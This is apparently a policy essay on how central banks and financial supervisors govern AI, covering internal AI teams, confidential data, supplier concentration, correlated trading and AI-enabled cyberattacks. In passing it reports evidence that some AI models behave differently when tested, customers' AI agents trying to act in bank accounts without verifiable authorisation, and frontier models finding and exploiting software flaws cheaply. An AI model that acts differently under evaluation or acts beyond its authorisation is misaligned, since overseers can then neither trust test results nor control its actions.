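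In the Irving Fisher Committee's survey from late 2024, far more central banks used AI than had a policy on it. Araujo and colleagues found that 30% had an internal policy, 5% had a public one, 33% were writing one, and 32% had none. About half of the respondents in emerging economies had no dedicated guidelines, while most in advanced economies had at least begun to develop them.

Three-quarters of central banks limited which AI tools their staff could use, for example by blocking websites or allowing confidential work only on systems without internet access. Only 35% had a policy, so at least 40% must have been restricting tools without one. This makes sense as a first step, because blocking a website is much quicker than writing a policy. But it doesn't help staff decide how much to check the output of the tools they are still allowed to use.

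Responsibility was often scattered. Individual business areas had developed 68% of AI projects, and a central unit had developed 20%. About 39% of central banks had a central structure for governing AI, usually outside the IT department, and another 39% had no governance function for it. (Araujo and colleagues write that more than half had none, which is true only if the 12% that answered "other" also had none.) Leaving projects to business areas has advantages, since bank examiners know better than a central office what they need. But two departments may unknowingly buy the same tool, or one may find a serious fault and have nobody to report it to.

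The survey is two years old, so many of the policies in preparation are probably finished. It also measures only whether a policy exists, not whether anyone follows it. Respondents were most concerned about privacy, cybersecurity and bias, so a typical policy may deal mainly with what staff can type into a chatbot and include little about explaining a risk score to a bank.

### The Czech National Bank's AI division

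The Czech National Bank moved its AI work from scattered projects to a central team this summer. According to the bank's *New AI Division to be established in the Information Systems Department* (2026), its board approved the division on 30 July and it began work two days later. Janis Aliapulios, who previously coordinated the bank's innovation hub, heads the division. Its staff come from existing teams, so the number of posts has not increased. The bank's *AI & Data Science* lists the division's tasks, which include designing the bank's AI architecture, coordinating projects, preventing duplication and setting the framework for AI across the bank. A coordination group previously handled some of these tasks.

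The bank already used AI to help with formal decisions on licences for crypto-asset services. In 2025 it received 258 applications under new EU rules, more than any other EU country received. AI tools checked the documents for missing information and for contradictions between them, and the bank's experts decided whether to grant each licence. An applicant can understand and dispute a finding such as "your business plan and your application name different directors" without knowing anything about language models. Applicants whose papers the software found no fault with may be at greater risk of unfair treatment, if experts read those papers less carefully than a competitor's. The bigger danger for the public, as with bank filings, is that a tool misses a serious defect and nobody checks the documents again.

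The division is better suited to coordinating AI work than to controlling it. Its stated aim is to speed up the use of AI, but it also sets the framework that AI projects have to follow, which combines roles that the three lines of defence are meant to separate. The bank says the division will maintain the highest standards of data protection and security, but the announcement doesn't mention an independent validator. The risk or audit department may well do this job. If neither does, giving it to even two people who report outside the division would be a large improvement.

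Staffing could make this harder. In *ČNB založila sekci pro AI*, an article for the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, Sedlák quotes the Czech National Bank's governor, Aleš Michl, as saying that the bank has laid off 5% of its staff because it can now work more productively, while giving cybersecurity and technology an unlimited budget. Validation mostly takes the time of experienced people who can recognise a wrong answer. A bank that spends all its savings from AI on more AI may have too few of them.

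### Confidential data

Supervisors hold unpublished figures from banks, inspection findings and lists of banks they are worried about. If such a list leaked, depositors might start a run on banks that would otherwise have survived. AI creates several new ways for confidential information to leak. An AI company may store what users type and train later models on it, and a model trained on confidential documents may reproduce parts of them. A document search tool could also show employees files they have no permission to open, unless it checks each user's access rights before retrieving anything.

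The BIS task force recommends deciding which classes of information may go into which AI tools, and classifying each model by the most sensitive data used to train it. A central bank that trains a model on inspection reports should therefore keep the model as confidential as the reports. This is a good reason to use retrieval instead of training for the most sensitive material, since a central bank can remove a document from a search index much more easily than from a trained model.

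Data can also become more sensitive when software combines them. The World Bank gives the example of AnaCredit, the ECB's database of loans to companies and other legal entities, which was not meant to hold information on individuals. In 2025 the ECB acknowledged that some people could be identifiable from it, because a firm's name may include its owner's name and appear next to an address. AI makes such links easier to find. Brazil's central bank can see every transaction on Pix, the instant-payment system it runs, so it could in principle infer a great deal about people's lives. The World Bank argues that central banks need rules on what a tool may infer from several datasets together, as well as on which datasets staff may open. It also wants people to have a way to challenge errors, which matters most in countries where going to court is slow or expensive.

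### Hosted and local models

A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and the central bank sends it questions over the internet. A local model runs on the central bank's own machines, which usually requires an open model, one that anyone can download. In an Irving Fisher Committee survey, 63% of responses reported using both open and closed models, 14% only closed ones and 14% only open ones. Araujo and colleagues found that central banks chose open models mainly to save money and depend less on suppliers. For cloud computing more generally, 35% of central banks used external providers in regular business, 39% were only testing them and 26% did not allow them.

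Hosted models are easier to start with, and the best are generally more capable than any model a central bank can download. The supplier maintains them and provides the computing power. But the central bank has to trust the supplier's promises about the bank's data, and the supplier can change the model, raise the price or withdraw the service. Nearly half of the authorities in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models, so such a decision by OpenAI could affect many supervisors at once. A change that improves the model for most customers could still make it worse at reading Czech bank filings. The central bank should therefore repeat its validation tests after every update, which is difficult if it doesn't know when the updates happen.

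With a local model, confidential data stay on the central bank's own systems, and the version changes only when the bank chooses. The bank can also store the model's files and rerun it years later if a firm appeals, which helps considerably with explainability. But it has to buy the hardware, find people to run it and fix security problems itself. Local models also carry supplier risks. The central bank rarely knows exactly what data the developer trained the model on, and moving the model onto its own server doesn't remove every bias or hidden weakness.

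The Czech National Bank uses both self-hosted and externally hosted AI models. Since spring 2026, all its employees have had access to an internal chat platform with Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The bank's server does all the processing, so staff can use the platform for sensitive data. They also have Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and selected experts have ChatGPT Enterprise. Central Banking's *CNB to create dedicated department to implement AI* likewise reports that the bank has built its own AI systems for data safety but plans a hybrid solution.

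A medium-sized central bank can afford the hardware for this. The Czech National Bank tested the idea on a borrowed server in autumn 2025, then bought one with four Nvidia H200 chips and added four more in October 2026. The original four chips have 564 gigabytes of memory in total. The two language models have about 120 billion parameters each, so at one byte per parameter they need roughly 240 gigabytes together, which leaves plenty of room for documents and conversations. Smaller central banks could manage with less, because sorting correspondence or extracting figures from a standard form doesn't require the most capable model. In an overview published in March 2026, the BIS noted growing interest in small language models, which are cheaper, more limited and tailored to particular tasks.

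For most central banks, a mixture like the Czech one seems sensible, with hosted models for public documents and local ones for confidential data. This only works if the local tools are good enough that staff aren't tempted to paste an inspection report into something better. The BIS task force suggests analysing network traffic to find unauthorised AI use, but that won't catch an examiner who photographs a page with a private phone. Asking staff what is wrong with the approved tools, and fixing it, would probably prevent more leaks than monitoring would.

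A central bank should also test a replacement model before it needs one. On the Czech platform, staff can already choose between models from two companies, so the bank could keep working if it had to drop one. It would still have to run both on the same questions, ideally from its own past cases, to learn which tasks the other model can take over.

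## Finding out where financial firms depend on AI

A central bank can list its own AI models by asking its staff, but it is much harder to find out which models a few hundred banks, insurers and investment funds rely on. Most authorities have barely started. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked about 120 authorities what data they collect on firms' use of AI.

| Subject of the data | Collect now | Plan to within two years | No such plans |
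|---|---|---|---|
| Levels and patterns of AI adoption | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Model risk and data quality | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| Indirect signs of AI adoption | 12% | 28% | 59% |
| AI-driven market correlations | 5% | 37% | 57% |

Even if every authority carries out its plans, about two-fifths will still have no data on adoption in early 2028. Only six of 115 authorities track market correlations. Some of the others don't oversee markets, so this figure somewhat overstates the neglect, but six is still very few for something Adrian wants supervisors to map.

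Adoption figures alone wouldn't help much. A supervisor that learns 80% of its banks use AI still doesn't know whether they would all sell the same bonds at the same time, or whether they would all lose their fraud checks if one company's data centre failed. Supervisors need different data to assess each of these risks.

### Acting alike and losing the same supplier

Correlated behaviour is when many models react the same way to one signal, and common dependency is when many firms rely on one supplier and all lose it at once. Either can occur without the other, although Adrian puts both into a single priority and people often call both "concentration".

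Twenty funds might use models from twenty developers and still all sell bonds when an inflation figure comes out high, because every model was trained on the same price history, in which bonds fall on such days. Twelve banks, on the other hand, might use one model for unrelated jobs, such as checking payments, answering customers and writing software. They wouldn't act alike, but they would all be disrupted if the model went offline. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a study for the ECB, similarly concluded that firms can share the risks of a technology while using it in quite different ways, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

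| | Correlated behaviour | Common dependency |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Many firms buy or sell together | Many firms lose a service together |
| Does anything have to break? | No, every model may work as designed | Yes, at the supplier or further up its supply chain |
| What a supervisor needs to know | Firms' trades and holdings, and what makes them sell | Firms' suppliers, and those suppliers' own suppliers |
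| What helps | Trading halts, varied strategies, spare capital and cash | Backup suppliers, manual procedures |
| What doesn't help | A backup supplier | A trading halt |

The two risks overlap when a widely used model stays online but gives wrong answers. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this possibility in a speech in Milan on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). He said that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more widely (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). A backup supplier doesn't help until somebody notices that the answers are wrong.

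### Twelve banks with one supplier

A calculation shows why dependence on a common supplier is easy to miss. Suppose a country has 20 banks, and every AI supplier has a 1% chance of being down on any day. (Real suppliers do much better, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple.) In the first case, each bank has its own supplier and the outages are independent. In the second, 12 banks share one supplier and the remaining eight each have their own.

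With independent suppliers, the chance that at least twelve banks lose service on the same day is

P(K ≥ 12) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 12 to 20

K is the number of banks without service, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of 20. The sum is so small that such a day would effectively never happen. When twelve banks share a supplier, the chance equals the chance that the supplier fails.

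| On any given day | 20 independent suppliers | 12 banks share a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks without service | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one bank has no service | 18.2% | 8.6% |
| Chance that 12 or more have no service | About 1 in 9 billion billion | 1% |

Every bank is equally reliable in both versions, so neither a bank that looks only at its own contract nor a supervisor who examines banks one at a time would see a difference. But with the shared supplier, twelve banks would go down together on two or three days a year. A supervisor who only counted incidents would wrongly conclude that the shared supplier had made the system safer, because at least one bank would have an outage on about 22 of 250 working days, compared with 46 when all the suppliers are independent.

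How bad that is depends on how fast the harm grows with the number of banks without service. If one bank can't process payments, its customers can often use another, but this is much harder when twelve out of twenty banks are down. If the harm grows with the square of that number, the expected harm is about six and a half times as high with the shared supplier. If it grows only in proportion, the expected harm is the same in both versions.

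The version with twenty independent suppliers is also rather idealised. Twenty AI companies may well rent computers from the same cloud company, in which case their outages aren't independent. To find that out, a supervisor needs to map which companies the suppliers themselves depend on.

### How to map dependencies

To map dependencies on AI, a supervisor first collects a list from each firm of what it uses AI for and who supplies it. The supervisor then has to trace each supplier's own suppliers, because the overlap is often further up the chain. Suppose four banks each buy fraud-detection software from a different company. Two of those companies build on the same language model, and three run on the same cloud. The banks' contracts list four different suppliers, but one failure at the cloud company could stop fraud detection at three of the banks.

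The Cambridge survey suggests that overlap of this kind is common. Of the firms surveyed, 57% used Google's models, second only to OpenAI's, and the three largest cloud companies together served more than 80%. Among firms that used Google's cloud, 88% also used Google's models. The equivalent share was 35% for Microsoft and 23% for Amazon, though Microsoft's figure probably understates the overlap because its cloud also sells access to OpenAI's models. These percentages don't show how firms use the models, so a bank that uses one to check payments counts the same as a bank that uses one to edit emails.

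A useful map of financial firms' dependence on AI needs to record how much each use matters. For each important use, a supervisor would want to know the model and version, the companies between the bank and the model, whether the AI acts without a person's approval, how long the bank could manage without it, and what would replace it. If twelve banks all name the same backup supplier, that company could face twelve new customers within an hour and may not have the computing power to serve them.

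The European Union already has a working example, although its authorities built it for information technology in general. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets first collected these registers, then used them to identify the suppliers the financial system depends on most. A contract for cloud services may or may not include AI, so supervisors still have to find out which entries involve it. Even so, adding a few questions about AI to an existing register is much easier than creating a new one.

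### Supervising the suppliers

Adrian cites the ECB and the Bank of England as having expanded their rules to cover critical suppliers. In the EU, however, the three supervisory authorities decide which suppliers count as critical. The ECB mainly checks how the large banks it supervises manage their technology risks. Weistroffer's study calls for stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

The EU authorities published their first list in November 2025. It named 19 suppliers, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups into large cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and makers of technology for finance. Under DORA, authorities choose suppliers using four criteria: how much a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.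 These criteria come fairly close to what the calculation above suggests measuring, since a supplier with three large customers who can't leave is more of a worry than one with twelve small customers who could switch easily.

Designated suppliers face yearly risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The EU authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per supplier, although staff from national authorities also join the examination teams. Some of these suppliers are among the world's largest and most complicated companies, so the inspectors will have to be very selective. Banks remain responsible for managing risks from their own suppliers.

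Britain started later and with a shorter list. The Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four critical third parties. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority have overseen them since 13 July, ten days before Adrian's article. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) says more designations will follow on a rolling basis.

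The British rules are an example of the minimum standards Adrian asks for. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the six fundamental rules for these suppliers to the high-level principles that financial firms already follow. The suppliers also face more detailed requirements on governance, risk management and supply chains. Principles still make sense when the technology changes, but they don't specify how much downtime is too much. For instance, 99.9% availability allows almost nine hours without service a year. Whether a bank can cope with that depends on whether the downtime is spread out at a few minutes a week or falls on one working day at the end of a month.

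Neither the EU's 2025 list nor Britain's first four designations include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft are on both lists through their cloud businesses, but a supervisor who checks whether a cloud company's servers stay up may not check what happens when an update changes a language model's behaviour. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a British parliamentary committee recommended in January that the major AI and cloud providers be designated by the end of 2026. Britain's July designations cover the cloud providers much better than the AI providers.

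Singapore has concentrated on the firms that use AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, its central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on managing AI risk in October 2026. Under the draft it had consulted on a year earlier, firms were expected to keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI and to rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Such inventories contain much of the information needed to map the sector's dependence on AI, and they also cover models that a firm has built itself, which a register of contracts would leave out. But to find out how many firms share the same suppliers, the supervisor would have to collect the inventories in a common format and compare them.

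### Can vetting make concentration worse?

Adrian warns that supervisors could make financial firms more dependent on the same AI providers if their rules implicitly favour a small approved set. Suppose it costs a supplier $2 million a year to answer banks' questions, pay for audits and prove that it meets the standards. That would be negligible for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but a fifth of revenue for a specialist with $10 million. The bank's purchasing staff also know that nobody will blame them for choosing the supplier that every other bank has chosen. Each bank's decision makes sense on its own, but together these decisions leave twelve banks depending on one supplier.

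The ESRB's *AI and systemic risk* (2025), from the scientific committee of the EU body that watches for risks to the whole financial system, discusses AI policy partly in terms of externalities, or harms that fall on others. A bank that chooses the most popular AI supplier gets all the benefit of that supplier's reliability, while the added risk of an outage that hits many firms at once falls mostly on everyone else.

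But vetting also makes suppliers safer. In the example of the twenty banks, if harm grows with the square of the number of banks without service, a shared supplier would have to be nearly ten times as reliable as the small suppliers it replaced to bring expected harm down to the level with independent suppliers. It could fail only about once in 960 days, rather than once in 100. A large cloud company with several data centres may well be that much more reliable than a start-up with one. If harm grows only in proportion to the number of banks, any improvement in reliability makes sharing the better choice. The argument for variety therefore depends heavily on how sharply harm rises as more banks lose service at once, which nobody has measured well for AI services.

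The warning also fits some kinds of regulation better than others. A list of suppliers that banks may use would probably have the effect Adrian fears. Under the British and EU rules, authorities instead designate suppliers whose failure would do a lot of damage, whether or not they are especially safe. British rules forbid designated suppliers to present their status as an endorsement, but banks may still read it as one. In the EU, suppliers that aren't on the list can apply to join it, and a company would be unlikely to ask for extra inspections unless it expected customers to value them.

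Regulation isn't the main cause of concentration. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* cites minutes from the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of financial and technology experts, which attribute concentration to "underlying characteristics of AI provision". Alternatives are scarcest for models and computing power, which are very expensive to build. If supervisors stopped vetting suppliers, most banks would still rent from the same few companies, and those companies would be less safe.

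So Adrian's warning is a good argument against approved lists but a weak one against supervising suppliers that already dominate. Supervisors can also make it easier for banks to choose a smaller supplier. Several banks could share one audit of it, and supervisors could ask for less paperwork when a bank uses a tool only for work that can wait a week. Supervisors could also expect a stronger backup plan from a bank as more of its competitors move to the same supplier. That would make the bank bear some of the risk it adds to the system, but supervisors would first need the map to know each supplier's share.

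### When many firms lose a supplier at once

Banks usually write contingency plans on the assumption that everyone else is operating normally. A bank may plan to switch to another supplier, hire contractors or send customers to a partner, but these plans can fail when a dozen banks try to use them at once.

In a speech at the ECB's Sintra forum on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than before. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 as an example of how a repair can cause an outage. CrowdStrike makes security software, and many of the organisations whose computers crashed had probably never considered that they depended on the company.

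Breeden asked whether key firms should be required to have a completely separate system to switch to, or to be able to rebuild core systems quickly from bare machines. Breeden also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as banks in Ukraine arranged to do under a programme launched in 2022. All of these measures are expensive, and they protect core banking systems more than AI. A separate copy of a bank's account records is useful in any outage, but a second copy of its fraud software doesn't help if both copies use the same AI model and that model goes down.

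For AI, the first step is to decide which uses can stop. A bank can manage for a week without a tool that summarises documents. If its payment checks fail, it has minutes to choose between letting payments through unchecked and holding them all back. An older, simpler model on the bank's own computers might catch fewer frauds, but using it would be far better than either choice. The supervisor's job is to check that the banks' separate plans work together. Shops and employers will be short of cash by the afternoon if all twelve banks hold back payments. Letting all payments through is also risky, because criminals will find out that no bank is checking them.

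### Stress tests for markets that move in seconds

In a conventional stress test, a supervisor describes a bad scenario and each bank works out its losses. This leaves out how firms' reactions affect one another, which is what worries Adrian.

Suppose ten funds hold the same shares, and each sells when the price has fallen by a set limit. Each fund's sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. Bad news then lowers the price by 2%. If the funds' limits are 2%, 3%, 4% and so on up to 11%, only the first fund sells, and the price stays at 2.5% below where it started. If all ten have a limit of 2%, they all sell and the total fall is 7%. A test that examined each fund separately would apply the same 2% shock to every fund in both cases and find no difference.

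The funds in this example could all use different AI models, or none at all. Different models reduce this risk only if they lead funds to act differently, and a shared risk limit can still make them act alike. A supervisor who counts model suppliers therefore measures at most part of this risk.

Trading records are more informative. If n funds each have net orders that typically vary by an amount s from day to day, and every pair of funds has a correlation of ρ, the typical size of their combined orders is

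s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For 20 funds with s equal to $10 million, that is about $45 million when the funds trade independently (ρ = 0), $116 million when ρ is 0.3, and $200 million when their trades are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). A market that easily absorbs $45 million may struggle with $200 million. The supervisor can estimate ρ from transactions without anyone explaining the models, which avoids some of the opacity problem. But correlations measured in calm months can be much too low for a crisis, when everyone is watching the same few numbers.

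Supervisors need simulations to learn about a crisis that hasn't happened. The Bank of England has already run multi-round exercises in which firms learn how others have reacted and then respond again. Breeden said that the bank is now running experiments with the Bundesbank and the BIS Innovation Hub to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. The simulations could also show whether building public goals into the agents' objectives helps. Supervisors will need to interpret the results carefully, because simulated traders don't lose real money, and Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently when tested.

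Speed mostly affects what can be done in time. If the ten funds take an hour to sell, an official can call them when the price is down by 4%, but if they take two seconds, only a mechanism already in place will help, such as the circuit breakers that exchanges use to halt trading automatically. The US flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share indices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, led regulators to add more circuit breakers. Breeden suggested that AI trading may need something similar, including kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a meltdown. A pause gives people time to find out whether the news is real, but it doesn't make anyone want to buy, and traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it comes.

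### How near is the market risk?

Market risk from autonomous AI is still mostly in the future. Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research. Both accounts fit Adrian's description of the changes so far as evolutionary. In *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026), the investment writer Joachim Klement discusses a simulation by Andrew Lo of MIT and colleagues of what happens as more investors rely on generative AI. Klement says he normally avoids writing about simulations but has no choice here because AI-driven investing isn't yet a major share of the market.

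This agreement offers limited reassurance. Breeden's evidence comes from a review by industry practitioners, and few authorities could check it independently, since only six in the Cambridge survey were tracking AI-driven correlations. Practice could also change quickly. In the same survey, 52% of firms were already at least piloting AI agents for some purpose, and 23% had moved past the pilot stage.

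Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports a November figure that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. They cited cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint. The figure therefore reflects broad concern about AI, but it is very little evidence of whether trading models will all sell at once.

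Correlated behaviour may well affect bank deposits before it affects trading. Barr warned that customers' AI agents could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move money automatically, which would leave the bank and its supervisor less time to respond. This could happen even if the agents were accurate and not malicious. According to EconoTimes, Barr said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without authorisation the banks could verify. Those attempts are far from a bank run, but banks have observed them, while most of the concerns about trading are still forecasts. Supervisors could start by asking banks what share of logins and transfers comes from agents, which banks will need to know for their own security anyway.

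Financial firms already depend on many of the same suppliers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers", and the Cambridge figures on clouds and models also suggest this. A supervisor with few staff should therefore map suppliers first. It would also be worth measuring now how closely funds trade together, while people still make most of the decisions. Without that baseline, there may be no way to tell in a few years how much of the herding is due to AI.

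## International cooperation on cyber defence and operational resilience

A shared supplier can fail by accident or because of an attack. An attacker can choose the most damaging day of the month, hit several countries at once and attack again after the repair. Adrian recommends stronger expectations of firms, exercises with AI-enabled attacks, better information sharing, and defensive AI "within clear guardrails". He describes each only briefly, but the June staff paper he wrote with colleagues goes into more detail. Authorities had already begun some of this work in the spring.

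### How the advice arose

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos), which it released only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. According to Adrian and colleagues, Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old. This ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training, so other developers' models were likely to gain it too.

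That happened within weeks. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin that the BIS published on 20 July, report tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a model has to find and exploit a planted flaw. Mythos succeeded at 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. (The IMF staff paper gives 73% for Mythos, citing the institute's first evaluation, from 13 April.)

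On 12 April IMF chief Georgieva warned that the global monetary system was not prepared for AI's growing risks, according to AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026). On 7 May IMF staff wrote that extreme losses from a cyber incident could make it hard for firms to borrow, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026) quotes their warning that "Defenses will inevitably be breached". The staff concluded that firms also have to limit how far an attack spreads and recover quickly.

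By then Adrian was repeating what many other officials had said. The European Systemic Risk Board warned on 7 July about systemic cyber risks from the most advanced models, according to a finance industry association's list of official publications on AI (GFMA, 2026). The Bank of England gave a similar warning in its stability report the same day, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for international coordination a week later.

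### Costs for attackers and defenders

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 per attempt with Mythos, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest. The cheapest models presumably fail more often, but at those prices a criminal could afford many attempts.

The bulletin's main argument is that AI may help attackers more than defenders even if both adopt it equally fast. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank has 500 systems, each with a 0.2% chance of having a flaw that an attacker finds before the bank fixes it. The chance of at least one way in is

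1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the bank uses AI to halve the chance of a flaw in each system, the overall chance only falls to 39%. If it instead divides its network so that only 50 of the systems lead to anything important, the chance of a serious break-in falls to about 10%. This supports the IMF's emphasis on containment, although dividing up an old bank's network can be slow and expensive.

Defenders are using the new tools. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Researchers and companies worldwide catalogued about seven critical flaws a day in 2018–21, ten in 2022–25 and almost 20 after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have also grown. More reported flaws can mean safer software in the long run, but only for users who install the fixes. Each fix also gives attackers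 a hint about where to look in software that hasn't been updated.

Defenders also have less time to react once someone has broken in. According to CrowdStrike figures cited by Adrian and colleagues, intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move to other parts of a network, 65% less than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions, so it has an interest in alarming figures. But even twice that time would be too short for most committees to meet and agree on a response.

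### Why one country isn't enough

| Recommendation | What a country can do alone | What it needs others for |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger expectations | Require its banks to fix serious flaws within days and restore payments within hours | Similar standards for the foreign banks and suppliers its banks depend on |
| Exercises | Rehearse with its own banks and agencies | Testing whether authorities abroad respond in time and give the public the same message |
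| Information sharing | Pass warnings between its own firms | Hearing about an attack abroad before it arrives |
| Defensive AI | Search its own software for flaws | Access to models built elsewhere, and fixes from foreign software makers |

Weak defences in one country can endanger the rest. Suppose banks in ten countries use the same payment network, and an attacker who gets into the banks of any one country can disrupt it. If nine of the countries each stop 99% of attacks and the tenth stops 80%, an attacker who tries all ten has a 27% chance of getting in somewhere. That chance would still be 20% if the nine strong countries stopped every attack, but it would fall to 13% if the tenth stopped 95%. Real payment networks have further defences, so one breach seldom does this much damage, but rich countries still have a selfish reason to help pay for poorer countries' security.

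### How an exercise works

The Group of Seven (G7) finished its latest cross-border exercise on 18 May. According to the Bank of Canada (2026), the exercise simulated a large cyberattack on all seven countries at once and brought together finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities. It tested improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication from earlier simulations and workshops. The G7 had run a similar exercise in 2024 and has also adopted a long-term plan to hold them more often.

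In a typical exercise, organisers write a scenario and reveal it to participants in stages. A Canadian bank might report at nine o'clock that its payments have stopped, and two European banks might report the same fault twenty minutes later. Participants have to decide whom to alert, whether to disconnect the banks from payment systems, and what to tell the public. Observers record how long each decision takes and what goes wrong. The most useful finding is often a mundane problem, such as an out-of-date phone number or a lawyer whose approval takes three hours.

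A scenario with AI-enabled attacks would have less time between events and more banks with the same flaw. It could also include a convincing fake recording of a central bank governor telling people to withdraw their money. The G7 announcement doesn't mention AI in the scenario or any problem the exercise revealed. Publishing every weakness would be unwise, but without some account of what went wrong, outsiders can't tell whether the authorities are improving.

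Adrian and colleagues also want exercises to cover the financial consequences of an attack. Suppose a large bank normally pays out and receives $20 billion a day. If its outgoing payments stop while other banks keep paying it, those banks will be $20 billion short by evening, even though nobody has lost any money. The central bank can lend them the difference in its own currency. If some of the missing payments are in dollars, a European central bank may first need to borrow dollars from the Federal Reserve. An exercise that includes only technology staff would not cover the shortfall or the lending.

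### How information sharing works in Japan

Adrian mentions that Japanese authorities worked with major institutions to assess their preparedness. On 24 April, the minister responsible for financial services met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks and the head of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The minister called the threat one "that is already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency (2026), Japan's financial supervisor. A working group first met on 14 May. Okasaka reported for Reuters that it had 36 members, including the Bank of Japan, internet banks and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI.

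Eight days later, the Financial Services Agency sent financial firms the group's advice and gave about a month as the general guideline for acting on it. The agency's *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions”* (2026) assumes that many flaws and fixes will appear at once and that firms can't deal with them all. It asks top executives to choose the most important services, such as internet banking, and to move staff to them from other projects. It also asks firms to check that their software suppliers have enough people to help many customers at once, including at night and on holidays.

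The agency says firms may need to test fixes less thoroughly to install them sooner, but warns that this could cause more system failures. It also asks firms to decide in advance when the danger of an attack would be great enough for them to shut down a service themselves. A bank that does this has to explain to its customers why it cut off their accounts before any attack had happened.

The agency also asks firms to exchange threat information through Financials ISAC Japan, an industry group. In such groups, a bank that discovers an intrusion typically sends the others technical signs of it, often without naming itself, and a label shows how far they may pass the warning on. The other banks can then search their own systems for the same signs without knowing which bank was attacked or how much it lost.

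Banks have too little incentive to search for software flaws on their own. Suppose 12 banks use the same software, and a hidden flaw would cost each of them $300,000 on average. If finding the flaw costs $1 million, no bank would pay that to protect only itself, although the search would save the group $3.6 million. Aldasoro and colleagues give this gap between private and shared benefits as the main reason for coordinated scanning and information sharing.

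Sharing information across borders also requires common definitions. A bank that operates in five countries may have to report one attack in five formats, each with its own definition of a serious incident. Adrian and colleagues want consistent definitions and reporting thresholds, in line with the Financial Stability Board's guidance, which includes a common reporting format from April 2025. This is probably the easiest part of the agenda to agree on, because countries can adopt a common format without disclosing confidential information.

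### Defensive AI and the BIS survey

Adrian and colleagues list five defensive uses of AI: spotting unusual behaviour on a network, detecting fraud and stolen accounts, helping staff respond to an attack, finding flaws in software, and preparing reports on cyber risk. Adrian says most central banks are adopting generative AI for such work or plan to, based on a BIS survey that he doesn't name.

His wording matches that in *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking*, by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024). They surveyed a BIS group of central banks' chief information security officers in January 2024 and received 32 responses. They report that 71% were already using generative AI and another 26% planned to within one or two years. But the question, given in a footnote, was "Are you currently using AI systems in your organisation?" It wasn't limited to generative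 AI or cyber security, so a central bank with a ten-year-old machine-learning tool for economic forecasts could have answered yes.

On a separate question about where central banks could benefit from AI, a majority (57%) chose cyber threat detection. But the question didn't cover use or plans, so the survey doesn't quite support Adrian's sentence. The survey also predates Mythos by more than two years, and the true figure may well be higher now.

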